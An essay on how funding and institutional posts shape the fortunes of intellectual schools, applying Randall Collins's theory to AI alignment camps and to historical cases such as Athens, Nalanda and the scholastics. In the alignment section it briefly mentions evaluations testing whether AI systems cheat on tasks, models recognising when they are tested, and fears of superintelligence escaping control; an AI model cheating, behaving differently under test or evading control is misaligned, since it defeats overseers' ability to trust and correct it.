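# How changes in funding and institutions affect the fortunes of intellectual schools and AI alignment camps

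## What is the material base of a school of thought?

A school of thought is a group of thinkers who share a basic position, argue against rivals and train successors. Examples include American pragmatism in philosophy and the Frankfurt School in social theory. The material base of a school is everything that lets its members make a living from its ideas, including salaries, somewhere to work, students, and journals or publishers willing to print their work.

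Tiryakian, in the encyclopedia entry *Sociology, Schools in*, uses "school" in a weak sense for people whose work shares a general outlook, whether or not they have met. A school in the strong sense has a central figure who lays down the principles and students who extend them, and its members cite one another and help one another get posts, grants and places to publish. Tiryakian's examples of strong schools include the sociologists at the University of Chicago after the First World War, who had research grants for their students, a university press that printed the students' monographs, and a leading journal edited at the university.

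A post in a strong school can also shape the work of whoever takes it. A contemporary of the nineteenth-century chemist August Kekulé guessed that Kekulé might have gone on producing research "cut to a single pattern" if he had accepted an assistantship with the famous Justus Liebig (quoted in Servos 1993). Kekulé later told others to free themselves from the spirit of the school.

### Posts and money

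The material base of a school of thought has two parts. The organizational base is the posts, buildings, training routes and publication venues the school uses. The financial base is the sources of money for those posts, such as donors, companies, governments and endowments.

A research group of five people may win a three-year grant but find no university or institute that will take it in. Many funders pay only established organizations, so the money may never arrive. If it does, the group still has nobody to sponsor a visa for its foreign member, and it cannot award doctorates, so it trains no successors. Another group of five may have offices in a university department, permanent posts for its two professors and new students every autumn, but have run out of grant money. The professors go on teaching and writing, but the three researchers on short contracts leave, and any experiment that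 needs expensive equipment stops.

The two parts can fail separately, although in practice they overlap, since a professor's salary is also money. The damage depends on the kind of work. Losing a grant would stop a team that rents thousands of computer chips, while a theorist who needs only paper and a few good colleagues can keep working.

The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross made a similar distinction in a 2005 theory of intellectual movements. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview, summarizes their propositions that a movement is more likely to succeed when it has resources such as research funding and jobs, and places where its members can spend sustained time with potential recruits. Success also depends on something funding doesn't supply, the members' skill in framing their ideas so that others in the field care about them. The Machine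 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published the interview. At least one group in the AI alignment field was therefore thinking about how movements succeed well before most of the events that might have taught it about the subject.

In *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), the sociologist Randall Collins follows networks of philosophers across Asia, the Islamic world and Europe. He claims that when religions, educational systems and publishing markets rise or fall, some networks can expand while others shrink and close down. But material resources are a "relatively minor part" of his explanation, as Schroeder notes in a review of the book. Collins puts more weight on rivalry within what he calls the attention space, the limited attention of an intellectual community, which supports only a few rival positions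 at once.

None of this necessarily applies to AI research. Tiryakian observes that schools are uncommon in the natural sciences, even when scientists quarrel fiercely over priority. Collins (2002), in *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, explicitly sets aside how far the natural sciences reach consensus. Some AI research is experimental, and an experiment can sometimes end an argument that philosophers would have continued for generations. Researchers may then abandon a line of work because it failed, even though it still has funding.

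### Alignment research and its camps

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, though definitions vary. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that current research deals in practice only with how systems behave, because scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. This leaves out much of what concerns people who worry mainly about the hidden goals of future systems.

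A camp is a school of thought within alignment research or the wider debate about AI risk. The following camps matter most to a discussion of funding and jobs.

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealized agents. Its topics include decision theory, the limits of rationality in an agent with finite resources, and "embedded agency", the problem of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* lists all three under this heading or close to it. Practitioners hope that a clear theory of agency will help people align systems far more intelligent than themselves. MIRI was for many years the best-known organization doing this work.

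Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Some researchers try to reconstruct the network's computation piece by piece, while others look for internal signs of something specific, such as deception. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how often the newer techniques beat simpler ones.

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, such as having two systems debate in front of a weaker judge. Casper and colleagues warn against treating these methods as purely good for safety, because they could also help developers build systems that no human can reliably monitor.

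Evaluations are tests of what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave, such as whether it can break into a computer network unaided or whether it cheats on a task when it has the chance. Almost every leading developer runs them, but with very uneven rigour. Some models can now tell when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust.

Macrostrategy is broad philosophical research on humanity's long-term prospects and the risks to them, of which AI is only one. Its best-known figure is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the whole field of AI safety back to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI.

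Advocates of halting or slowing AI doubt that technical methods will be ready in time, and want companies or governments to delay more capable systems until those methods are ready. Yudkowsky holds the most pessimistic view, that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape human control and cause human extinction.

AI ethics is better described as a rival to these camps than as one of them. Its researchers study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions about people, and ask whose interests a system serves, whereas alignment researchers ask whether the system does what its developer intended. The two sides quarrel partly over resources. Critics of AI safety argue that talk of human extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people AI is harming today. Critics of AI ethics reply that demands for justice are often too vague for engineers to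 act on.

AI ethics and AI safety have partly different material bases, though the evidence is better for jobs and venues than for money. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) drew their sample of AI ethics papers from two academic conferences, both dating from 2018. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety, so for that field they extended an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. They also state that the two communities have different funding sources, but they did not measure this and leave the institutional divide for sociologists to study through fieldwork.

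Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined authors on the same side. That figure probably overstates the divide, because the study sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of those with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both sides.

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom argue with each other in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each of the 3,555 papers in their sample engages with the other field, and they classed 95.4% as disengaged. In Collins's account, rival schools define themselves by attacking one another, but most researchers in these two fields seem not to do so in their papers. This suggests two separate attention spaces whose members compete for the same public money and newspaper coverage.

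The alignment camps differ considerably in how closely they fit the idea of a school. Agent foundations comes close to Tiryakian's strong sense of the term, with founding figures, a home institute and a technical vocabulary that outsiders find hard to follow. Evaluations is closer to a trade, practised by people who disagree about almost everything else in AI. A donor who moves money from one trade to another can change what researchers work on without changing their beliefs, so a shift in research activity is not necessarily evidence of a shift in belief.

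### Who pays, and what they ask for

Philanthropists, AI companies, universities and governments have all supported these camps, and each kind of supporter tends to want something different in return.

Philanthropic donors can pay for work that has no customers or academic department, so the more speculative camps have relied on them. These donors usually ask that the work bear on an outcome they care about, such as a lower risk of catastrophe, and they can reconsider each time a grant comes up for renewal. A group can satisfy such a donor without teaching classes or publishing in journals, but it is then exposed to any change in the donor's opinion. Philanthropy also pays for surveys of the field. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), funded *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the research firm Arb Research's annual catalogue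 of who works on what.

AI companies offer salaries, computing power and access to the newest models, which outsiders rarely get. They have more use for research that makes a product behave well than for theorems about ideal agents. Arb Research's catalogue estimates that more than 500 full-time staff adjust models by optimizing their output, mostly in the companies' own product-training teams, and describes most of the industry as funding this work. Whether all of it counts as safety research is debatable. Companies can also ask employees to keep results secret, which makes it hard to found a school of thought on those results.

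Universities create and abolish posts slowly. They expect the academics who hold those posts to teach, publish in venues that other academics respect, and fit to some degree within an existing discipline. AI ethics has its own academic conferences and can meet these expectations fairly easily. Macrostrategy has more difficulty because research on the next million years doesn't belong to any particular department. Much alignment work also first appears as a preprint or blog post, which a hiring committee may not know how to evaluate.

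Governments want help with problems that ministers have to answer for, and the Singapore agenda shows how this affects the way research is presented. Singapore's government convened the meeting behind the agenda in May 2026. Although more than 100 contributors from companies, universities, civil society and government institutes took part, the document opens by sorting its priorities under seven policy areas. The first six are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, and openly downloadable models. Loss of control over AI, the historic worry of the alignment camps, is seventh. The order may not be a ranking, but Casper and colleagues say they hope to inform research funding, and a camp can ask for public money more easily if it can describe its work under one of these headings.

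Recipients can bargain over these terms. When choosing partners, the research group Epoch AI considers whether a project's work will be public and whether Epoch will keep full editorial control over what it publishes, according to its *Support us* page. It allows exceptions to publication, such as for advice to governments on sensitive topics. A well-known group with several funders can insist on such conditions, but a group with only one probably has to accept the terms it is offered.

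### What it would mean for the base to decide

Did changes in material base decide which camps prospered? Prospering here means gaining recruits, posts, publications and attention from outside the camp. It differs from being right, since a camp could have the better argument and still run out of members.

Suppose a camp's funding doubles and its output doubles two years later. The money may have caused the growth, or the camp may have just produced an impressive result that attracted donors and students at about the same time. An outside event may also have affected both funding and output. The arrival of large language models, for example, gave researchers systems to experiment on and made several older research programmes seem less relevant, regardless of what donors did. Timing only partly separates these explanations, because a donor who foresees a camp's success will fund the camp before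 it succeeds.

Finding money behind successful schools proves little, because the failed ones may have had money too. Frickel makes a related complaint about his own field in the interview with Muehlhauser. He says single case studies reveal relatively little about the broader forces that produce intellectual movements, and he asks for explicit comparisons. The most useful comparisons involve a material base that changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the ideas it supported, as when a donor goes bankrupt or a new government reorganizes a ministry.

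## How is a change of base supposed to change which ideas prosper?

Collins expects events such as a donor's bankruptcy or the reorganization of a government ministry to change which ideas prosper, even though they don't immediately make anyone's argument better or worse. In his account, political and economic changes first build up or ruin the institutions that give intellectuals a living. The intellectuals then regroup to fill the room now available in the attention space.

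Lundberg (2014), in *Philosophical Thought and Its Existential Basis*, quotes a passage in which Collins separates three layers of causes. Economic and political structures shape the organizations that support intellectual life, those organizations allow networks to form among people who argue about the same questions, and the arguments produce the ideas. On this account, a war or a bankruptcy has no direct effect on ideas. If the posts at these organizations survive, perhaps because another donor funds them, the schools should carry on much as before.

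### From a post to a reputation

A post gives someone time, and Collins thinks material conditions affect intellectual life most by letting specialists devote themselves to old and new arguments. People with posts in the same place also meet, and learn from each other things they could not easily learn from books, such as which questions are opening up and how opponents are likely to reply. Lundberg explains that people at the edge of a network tend to hear about a new idea only after several rounds of debate.

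A school also needs to attract pupils and eventually find them posts. Prominent teachers attract the most pupils, so a school that loses its prominent teachers will probably lose recruits too. If it cannot find posts for the pupils it has already trained, no one will succeed its current teachers.

Collins adds a psychological link, emotional energy. This is the lasting confidence and drive that people get from gatherings where everyone concentrates on the same thing and shares the same mood, as in a good seminar. Attention from peers makes a thinker more confident and therefore more productive, and the extra work brings more attention. Those who get none lose heart, and many give up. A small loss of posts might therefore grow into a large loss of standing, as members become discouraged and pupils choose a livelier group.

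Good contacts and a post do not guarantee attention. Arthur Schopenhauer had studied under the Idealist philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte. He lectured at the University of Berlin in 1820, when Hegel's lectures were popular, but almost nobody noticed his. In Collins's view, the Idealists had already taken the available places. Schopenhauer gained a following only in the 1850s and 1860s, after opinion had turned against Hegel.

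The main evidence for these links is a count of who knew whom. For Greek philosophy between 600 BC and AD 600, Collins found that the eight most important thinkers had on average 3.8 known contacts among their predecessors and contemporaries, and 4.0 among their followers. For 237 minor thinkers, the averages were 0.7 and 0.4. But this gap may exist because historians take more trouble to record the friends and pupils of famous people. Lundberg also points out that the contacts can explain the fame only if they came before it.

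Collins measured importance by the number of pages that histories of philosophy give to each thinker. Fuller's *In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy* (2000) objects that professional philosophers wrote these histories of their own field in the twentieth century and gave an airbrushed account of the past. The page counts are good evidence of who became famous among later professionals, but much weaker evidence about schools that did well for a while and then disappeared.

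Emotional energy is harder still to test, because Collins infers it from the networks rather than observing it directly. Lundberg criticizes him for not examining letters, diaries or records of meetings, which are plentiful from the eighteenth century onwards. Gilbert (2016), in *Elias and the Sociology of Ideas*, calls it a kind of black box and offers the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard as a counterexample. Collins connects Kierkegaard to the famous German philosopher Friedrich Schelling, whose lectures he attended. But Kierkegaard found the lectures disappointing, there is no sign that he sought a private conversation with Schelling, and parts of his first major work began as notes he wrote in his early twenties. The other philosophers he knew in Copenhagen are too obscure to count as powerful contacts in Collins's scheme.

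Lundberg thinks the whole explanation depends on emotional energy, because without it a change in the material base might not affect the attention space. That seems too strong when a school loses posts, because a school that cannot pay anyone will have trouble training successors, however much emotional energy its members have.

### Why growing schools split and shrinking schools combine

Collins holds that an attention space usually supports three to six schools for more than a generation or two. A single school would have nobody to argue with, and two opposed schools give a third the chance to disagree with both. When there are more than six, schools struggle to recruit enough followers to survive.

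The philosopher Anthony Quinton, who reviewed Collins's book for The New York Review of Books in 1999, accepts the limit but explains it more plainly, saying that a philosopher busy with his own ideas can manage only two or three rival positions well enough to defend himself against them. Quinton also suspects that the figure of six comes from the traditional lists of six classical schools in India and in China. The exact number probably deserves little weight, since Collins's argument requires only that the number of positions people can follow does not keep rising with the number of posts.

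When one school gains posts while its rivals lose theirs, people who used to argue with the rivals can give their attention to other disputes. Members of the growing school can attract that attention by disagreeing with one another. The ambitious ones have good reason to do so, since a pupil who repeats a famous teacher's ideas remains less known than the teacher. Disagreeing is also less risky than it was, because there are enough posts and pupils for both sides. The German Idealists, for example, divided into several rival positions around 1800, when the new research universities were giving philosophers careers.

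A shrinking school, by contrast, may have too few pupils to fill its seminars and too few readers to keep a journal going, and its old disputes with a neighbouring school start to look minor beside the threat from outsiders. The two schools can pool what they have left. Sometimes they only defend each other in public, but sometimes they combine their ideas into a new position. Collins gives the example of Dharmakirti, a philosopher of medieval India, whom he places in the period when the Buddhist monastic universities were losing their support. He counts Dharmakirti's synthesis among the peaks of world philosophy.

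Schools can produce original work both when they split and when they merge. People in a splitting school have to sharpen differences that nobody noticed before, while people merging two schools have to find principles general enough to cover both. So a burst of brilliant work is a poor sign of whether a school is rising or falling, and its posts and pupils are a better one.

### Why criticism seldom destroys a well-supported school

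Collins goes further, arguing that schools with a secure material base do not give up their basic framework and can withstand "any level of criticism by their enemies". His model is the four main schools of Hellenistic Greece, the Platonists, Aristotelians, Stoics and Epicureans. They owned property and had a steady income, and for several centuries they refined their standard disputes without abandoning their positions.

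A well-supported school can survive criticism partly because it controls appointments. If it chooses its own teachers, it can ignore critics who work elsewhere and keep their books off its curriculum. Collins also borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's point that people can adjust a system of ideas in many places while keeping its overall shape. A clever objection may therefore lead only to a small repair, or even push the defenders into a more extreme version of their view. On this account, a well-supported school collapses when a change in the material base brings it down together with its allies and rivals.

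This part of the explanation applies least to the natural sciences. Collins calls modern natural science "rapid-discovery science". Schroeder explains that small groups of scientists use new equipment to discover things, agree about them, and quickly move on to the next discovery. A scientist who keeps defending the losing side of an old dispute misses the next discovery, even with a secure job.

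### Rival explanations

Marx and Engels, in *The German Ideology*, connect material conditions to ideas more directly. They write that "the ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas", because the class that owns the factories and land also controls the means of producing ideas, and people without those means are generally subject to its thinking. On this view, research paid for by an AI company will produce ideas that suit AI companies.

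Collins replies that intellectuals value an idea because it is new and answers a rival within their own field, not because powerful people already believe it. He would expect one company's researchers to form opposing groups, each with reasons for thinking the others mistaken. Ownership alone cannot explain disagreement among people who work for the same institution. Lundberg quotes the philosopher Lars Bergström, who observes that people in the same university department, with much the same education and background, can hold opposite views.

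It could still explain which disagreements never arise because nobody will pay for one side. Collins's description of the Idealists is compatible with this. He says their philosophy, which emphasized freedom and the unfolding of ideas, was an ideological counterpart to the professors' campaign for posts based on original research. So the content of the ideas suited the base that supported them, as Marx and Engels would expect, even though the Idealists disagreed among themselves.

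The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's view falls somewhere between those of Marx and Collins. His *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès* (1975) introduced the idea of a "scientific field" to oppose the picture of scientists as one exceptional community free of domination. A field is an arena in which people compete for rewards that have their full value only inside it, such as the respect of other physicists. Outside interests influence the competitors, who have to translate those interests into the field's own language. In Lundberg's summary, Bourdieu reads Martin Heidegger's *Sein und Zeit* (1927) as the revolutionary conservatism of 1920s Germany turned into philosophy. Collins would look first at Heidegger's teachers and philosophical opponents.

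The two sociologists also disagree about who starts an intellectual revolt. Bourdieu expects it from newcomers who lack standing and attack the established view, whereas Collins expects it from well-connected pupils of the last generation's leaders, who need to break with their teachers to be noticed. Lundberg judges Bourdieu's explanation more powerful, mainly because it keeps a link between politics and philosophy without treating philosophy as politics in disguise. Bourdieu's approach has a drawback for studying donors, because an investigator who looks for a donor's interests in translated form can probably find them in almost any research programme.

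Many researchers would say that all three leave out the obvious explanation, that some arguments are better than others. Quinton makes this case well, comparing institutions to the oxygen a fire needs, a condition of philosophy but not the cause of any particular philosophy. He compares Collins to a man deaf from birth who has written a learned book about opera. Philosophers want fame, but they also believe they are right and their opponents wrong, and Collins says little about why some ideas attract people while others lose their hold. Quinton also notes that European philosophy was comparatively barren for most of the eighteenth century, though external conditions were much better than in the seventeenth, which was war-torn but highly creative.

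Collins could answer that peace and prosperity matter only through the posts they create, and that he never set out to predict which ideas would be true. He accepts that thinkers sincerely pursue truth. But Quinton's objection still bears on which schools prosper. If pupils choose teachers partly by the quality of their arguments, a school with strong arguments will recruit better than a weaker rival with the same number of posts.

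Frickel takes nearly the opposite view in his interview with Muehlhauser. He says the common belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken, and that ideas succeed when their champions build networks and alliances. He considers new ideas necessary but not sufficient. His example is the American dispute over climate change, in which deniers organized first and blocked policy despite the scientists' better data. This shows that organization can beat evidence in politics, but it is less convincing about science, since Frickel does not claim that the deniers won over climate scientists.

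There is some evidence that both sides are partly right. In *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*, Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023) used computers to identify nearly 60,000 new scientific ideas introduced over two decades from 1993, and they attribute the spread of these ideas to both social factors and the ideas' internal structure. That makes either extreme hard to defend, at least for science, though the finding concerns single concepts and not whole schools.

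Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, give resources a smaller role than a purely material theory would. They study organized attempts to change a field against resistance from others in it, including failed ones. In their account, funding and jobs matter, but so do places to meet recruits and persuasive framing. A movement is also more likely to start when people of high standing are unhappy with the dominant ideas of the day. Their complaint gives others a reason to join, and such people can take the risk more safely than most.

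A movement can therefore have plenty of money and still fail, for instance because no respected figure shares its complaint. Frickel and Gross do not say how much each condition matters. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), an essay on their theory, objects that they list favourable conditions without showing in much detail how those conditions produce success. Collins's account is easier to test because he specifies a sequence of events.

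### A worked example with invented numbers

A hypothetical field has 100 research posts. Universities pay for 60 of them and a private foundation pays for 40. Schools A, B and C each hold 20 of the university posts, and schools D and E each hold 20 of the foundation posts. A school needs at least 15 posts to teach students, run a journal and offer its best graduates a job. All the figures are made up, and no real field has so clear a threshold.

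The government now halves the universities' research posts, from 60 to 30. If the universities do this by not replacing people who leave, and three leave each year, the cut takes ten years. At first, the cut only keeps young researchers from being hired. The senior members of A, B and C go on publishing, so someone who counted their papers might conclude that the cut had done no harm.

By the end of the decade A, B and C have ten posts each, too few for any of them to survive alone. Together they have 30. Collins would expect them to stop attacking each other, share a journal and perhaps develop a common position. The foundation's schools have gained no posts, but their share of the field has risen from 40% to 57%, and the number of separate positions has fallen from five to three.

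The attention space now has room for more positions, but D and E, with 20 posts each, are too small to divide into two schools of 15. If the foundation later expands from 40 posts to 60, each will have 30 and can split in half. The field then has five positions again and 90 posts, almost as many as at the start. Four of the five positions now descend from D and E, a change that counts of schools and posts would not show.

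The rival explanations suggest other things to look for. If the best arguments win and school B had them, the foundation should start hiring B's unemployed graduates, or D's own pupils should adopt B's views. Marx and Engels would expect the foundation's schools to agree on whatever suits its owners, even if they disagreed about other things. Frickel and Gross would ask whether B still had the support of a respected senior figure and whether B's members could explain their work to the foundation's researchers. It therefore matters where people and ideas go after a cut, which a count of surviving posts would not show.

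### Five predictions

Collins's account yields five testable predictions, though he does not list them in this form and leaves their timing vague. He thinks in generations of about 33 years, so a test on a faster-moving field has to set a shorter period in advance. Otherwise, no result could count against his account.

1. A school that loses its material base will lose members after a delay. Its established members keep working for a while, but it recruits and places fewer pupils. The evidence would count against this if the school went on recruiting at its old rate for many years without finding new support. If recruitment was already falling before the money went, the loss of money may be a consequence of decline and not its cause.

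2. A school that grows quickly will split. Its members will begin to disagree about basic questions, and the factions will recruit separately. A school that doubled its posts and stayed united would be evidence against the prediction, and so would a finding that schools of constant size split just as often. Ordinary specialization, in which people work on different problems while agreeing about the fundamentals, does not count as a split.

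3. Shrinking schools will form alliances or merge their ideas. The opposite outcome is easy to imagine, because people who compete for a dwindling number of jobs may fight harder than before. If shrinking schools mostly turned on each other, or died out separately, Collins would be wrong. A joint grant application is weak evidence in his favour, since people will sign one without changing their views.

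4. A secure material base will protect a school from criticism. To refute this, one would need a school whose members gave up their basic position because of an argument or an experiment while their posts and funding were safe. Such cases are most likely in experimental fields, where Collins's claim is weakest to begin with. If the funders had already hinted that they were losing interest, the case would prove very little.

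5. A new material base will favour the people who helped to build it. Collins reports this of the German Idealists, who led the university reform and were in the ascendant when the research university took shape, but he does not present it as a general law, so it is the least secure of the five. If most of the new posts, pupils and attention went to people who had played no part in creating them, the prediction would fail. Even a success would be ambiguous, because the people able to found an institution are often the ones whose ideas were already gaining ground.

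## Do the monasteries, universities and courts of the past bear the theory out?

Collins developed his account from the history of philosophy, so the same history cannot test it very strictly. Dates can still count against it, because a school's material base explains little if the school's ideas changed long before the base did, or several centuries afterwards. Five of his cases have dates firm enough to check.

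### The schools of Athens

Plato founded the Academy, the first of the four Greek schools, in the 380s BC, and Aristotle founded the Lyceum, the second, in 335 BC. Epicurus and Zeno the Stoic founded the other two between 306 and 301 BC, according to Collins (2007) in *Социология философий*, a Russian translation of his book's introduction.

At just that time, in about 307 BC, Athens made it illegal to run a philosophical school without the city's permission, then repealed the law within a year or so. Epicurus settled in the city around then and bought a garden, which he left in his will for his successors to use. Aristotle's successor Theophrastus made a similar bequest. A school with property could continue after its founder died, and the timing in Epicurus's case fits Collins's theory well.

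The theory fits the Stoics less well. Zeno taught in a public colonnade, and there is no good evidence that his school owned a building. Stoicism still became arguably the most influential of the four schools, while the Lyceum, which did have property, faded after its third head died in about 269 BC.

The Academy is a bigger problem for Collins's claim that secure schools keep their basic framework. It still had its property when its new head, Arcesilaus, turned it towards scepticism in the 260s BC. Its members spent the next two centuries arguing against every claim to certain knowledge. Arcesilaus claimed to be returning to the method of Socrates, so a defender of Collins could call the change a reinterpretation of Plato. But if the framework survived such a large reversal, it is hard to see what would count as abandoning it.

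Collins's idea that weakening schools merge fits the evidence better here. A Roman army sacked Athens in 86 BC, after the head of the Academy had already fled to Rome. Within a few years his former pupil Antiochus of Ascalon was teaching that Plato, Aristotle and the Stoics had agreed on the essentials. But the merging had started earlier, since the Stoic Panaetius, who died in about 110 BC, had borrowed freely from Plato and Aristotle.

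New money did not reverse the decline. In AD 176 the emperor Marcus Aurelius endowed salaried chairs in Athens for all four schools. About a century later the Stoics and Epicureans had almost disappeared as active schools, and the Platonists had absorbed much of what the Stoics taught. The chairs may not have survived the third-century wars, so this is only weak evidence against Collins.

### Nalanda and the date of Dharmakirti

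Nalanda, in what is now the Indian state of Bihar, was the most famous of the Buddhist monastic universities. When the Chinese pilgrim Faxian visited at the start of the fifth century, he mentioned only a shrine there. The historian Sukumar Dutt, quoted in the blog post *nalanda surviving manuscripts* (2015), dates its growth from the sixth century to the ninth and its decline from the ninth to the thirteenth. Raiders destroyed it in about 1200, with historians' dates ranging from 1197 to around 1202.

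It depended on income from land. The Indian news site ThePrint describes monasteries that owned villages, collected rent and received gifts from royal families and officials, who believed that the monks' rituals could bring rain or military victory. The holdings seem to have grown over time. Accounts of the Chinese monk Xuanzang's studies there in the 630s and 640s mention the revenue of about 100 villages, and Yijing, another Chinese monk who came to study in the 670s, reported more than 200.

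Collins counts Dharmakirti's synthesis among the "last gasps" of an Indian Buddhism that had lost its material support. But Dharmakirti lived too early for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as a rough contemporary of the Hindu philosopher Kumarila, who flourished in the later seventh century, and some scholars place him as early as the sixth. Nalanda was still growing in both periods. It was destroyed more than five centuries after Dharmakirti, or at least fifteen of Collins's 33-year generations. Even the period of decline that Dutt describes began more than a century after him.

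Collins gives no dates in the passage where he makes this claim, and his best defence is probably that Nalanda was unusual. Xuanzang saw many deserted monasteries elsewhere in India, so Buddhism may have been losing local support while a few large monasteries grew richer. An EBSCO reference article on Nalanda reports a similar explanation for Buddhism's eventual disappearance from India, which is that it depended on a few large centres and had little local organization, whereas Hinduism had plenty of lay supporters. On this reading, Dharmakirti was defending a religion whose local support had already shrunk.

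He certainly faced stronger opponents. Carpenter's *Epilogue* describes how intellectual activity intensified in the seventh century among both Buddhists and non-Buddhists. But strong opponents are enough to explain why he wrote such ambitious philosophy, so the explanation doesn't require a loss of land or patrons.

Dharmakirti's work fits the description of a synthesis better in its content than in its date. Some Buddhists believed that objects exist outside the mind, and others denied it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dharmakirti was ultimately an idealist, yet he argued most of his philosophy from a standpoint that accepts external objects, and took great trouble to satisfy both sides. His predecessor Dignaga had done the same. Dignaga probably worked around the year 500, at the very beginning of Nalanda's rise, when Buddhists had little material reason to unite.

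India still produced important Buddhist philosophers after Dharmakirti. The Pala kings, who ruled Bengal and Bihar from about 750, founded several more monastic universities. Shantarakshita taught at Nalanda in the eighth century and, as Carpenter notes, mastered the various forms of Buddhist philosophy and its rivals' philosophies. Buddhists were still writing highly technical works on logic at Vikramashila, another of these universities, in the eleventh century. According to ThePrint, the monasteries of eastern India were losing importance by then, so the raids destroyed institutions that were already in decline.

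Collins's account of what happened after 1200 is better supported. Without monasteries to train successors, Buddhists soon ceased to be serious opponents in Indian debates. In Tibet, where Shantarakshita had helped to found the first monastery, monks continued to study and dispute Dharmakirti's logic for centuries. The same body of thought died out in India after losing its institutions but survived in Tibet with new ones, which is about as good a comparison as the history of philosophy offers. Collins did not use it, and he says in his preface for Russian readers that he had been unable to follow the Indian philosophies that developed further in Tibet.

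He also claims that the victorious Hindus split into new schools. They did, but Shankara, who founded one of the most important, was active around 710, nearly 500 years before Nalanda fell. In a passage reproduced on the website Quotewise, Collins describes Hindu scholars since 1500 as combining and systematizing old doctrines "in defense against alien conquerors". That is hard to reconcile with the history of Navadvipa, a town in Bengal where Hindu scholarship flourished under a Muslim sultan who took the throne in 1493. The town became the leading centre of a new school of logic. Money and political stability seem to have mattered more to these scholars than their ruler's religion.

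### Chinese monasteries and the civil service

In 845 the Chinese emperor Wuzong ordered most Buddhist monasteries closed. Officials counted 4,600 monasteries demolished and more than 260,000 monks and nuns returned to ordinary life. The emperor died the next year and his successor relaxed the policy, but the scholarly Buddhist schools that relied on large endowed monasteries and their libraries never regained their old standing.

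The Chan school, the ancestor of Japanese Zen, recovered much better, perhaps because it depended less on the court and on libraries. Over the following century Chan Buddhists came to recognize five rival lineages, the kind of split Collins would expect. However, Chan had been growing since well before 845, and a rebellion in the 750s had already damaged the older schools, so the suppression probably sped up a change already under way.

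Collins dates the Neo-Confucians, who revived Confucian philosophy partly in opposition to Buddhism, to about 1040–1100. He calls theirs the most important movement in Chinese philosophy since the Warring States period, more than a thousand years earlier. It began with the brothers Cheng Hao and Cheng Yi, their teacher, one of their neighbours and a cousin of their father. By then almost two centuries had passed since the suppression, too long for the closing of the monasteries to be the movement's immediate cause.

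Another change in the base, the growth of the civil service examinations, fits the theory more closely. From the late 970s, emperors of the new Song dynasty raised the number of men who passed the highest examination from a few dozen a year to well over a hundred. Many times more studied for it, and they all needed teachers and books on the Confucian classics. The Cheng brothers belonged to the second or third generation to grow up under the larger system, about when Collins would expect a new base to have produced a new school.

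But the examinations did not favour Neo-Confucian ideas at first. In the 1190s the government banned the movement's teaching as "false learning", and Zhu Xi, who did the most to systematize it, died in 1200 while the ban was in force. China's Mongol rulers did not make his commentaries the standard for the examinations until 1313. The school had won followers in private academies long before the state adopted its doctrine.

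Official adoption then protected it, since Zhu Xi's readings remained the standard until the government abolished the examinations in 1905. Rival thinkers, such as Wang Yangming in the early sixteenth century, attracted large followings but did not displace his readings from the syllabus. This supports Collins's view that criticism seldom destroys a well-supported school. But such protection has a drawback in his account, because he regards periods dominated by a single position as stagnant.

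### University scholastics and court philosophers

The scholastics were the philosophers and theologians of the medieval universities. By the late Middle Ages they had three main schools: the followers of Thomas Aquinas, the followers of Duns Scotus, and the nominalists, who held that general terms such as "humanity" name nothing beyond individual things. Their universities multiplied, from around twenty in Europe in 1300 to more than sixty in 1500.

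Growth did not make them more original. Collins calls his chapter on the period "Academic Expansion as a Two-Edged Sword", and he counts the increasingly intricate logic of the later scholastics as a kind of stagnation. So he does not believe that more posts always mean better philosophy. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting what a particular expansion will do, because growth can lead either to a creative split or to routine.

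Princely courts meanwhile offered critics of the scholastics another living, which let them argue for views that a university faculty would have been slow to reward. Lorenzo Valla attacked scholastic logic in the 1430s and 1440s while working for the king of Naples. In the 1460s Cosimo de' Medici, the ruler of Florence in all but name, gave Marsilio Ficino a house and the leisure to translate Plato. Galileo left his chair at the University of Padua for the Medici court in 1610, and asked for the title of philosopher as well as mathematician.

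The displacement took about two centuries, if we date it from Valla to René Descartes's main works in the 1630s and 1640s. Most universities went on teaching Aristotle throughout, so the scholastics kept their posts even as they lost the attention of the leading thinkers. They had not run out of ideas either. Quinton's review in The New York Review of Books points out that there is hardly any gap between Francisco Suárez, whom he calls the last great scholastic, and Francis Bacon, who died in 1626.

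Collins allows for this case when he writes that new bases may destroy old ones "or upstage them". But it is harder to tell that a university has been upstaged than that a monastery has been destroyed, because the main sign is that other people's ideas have become more interesting, which is what the theory has to explain. The spread of printing after the 1450s and the success of the new mathematical science are at least equally plausible causes of that change.

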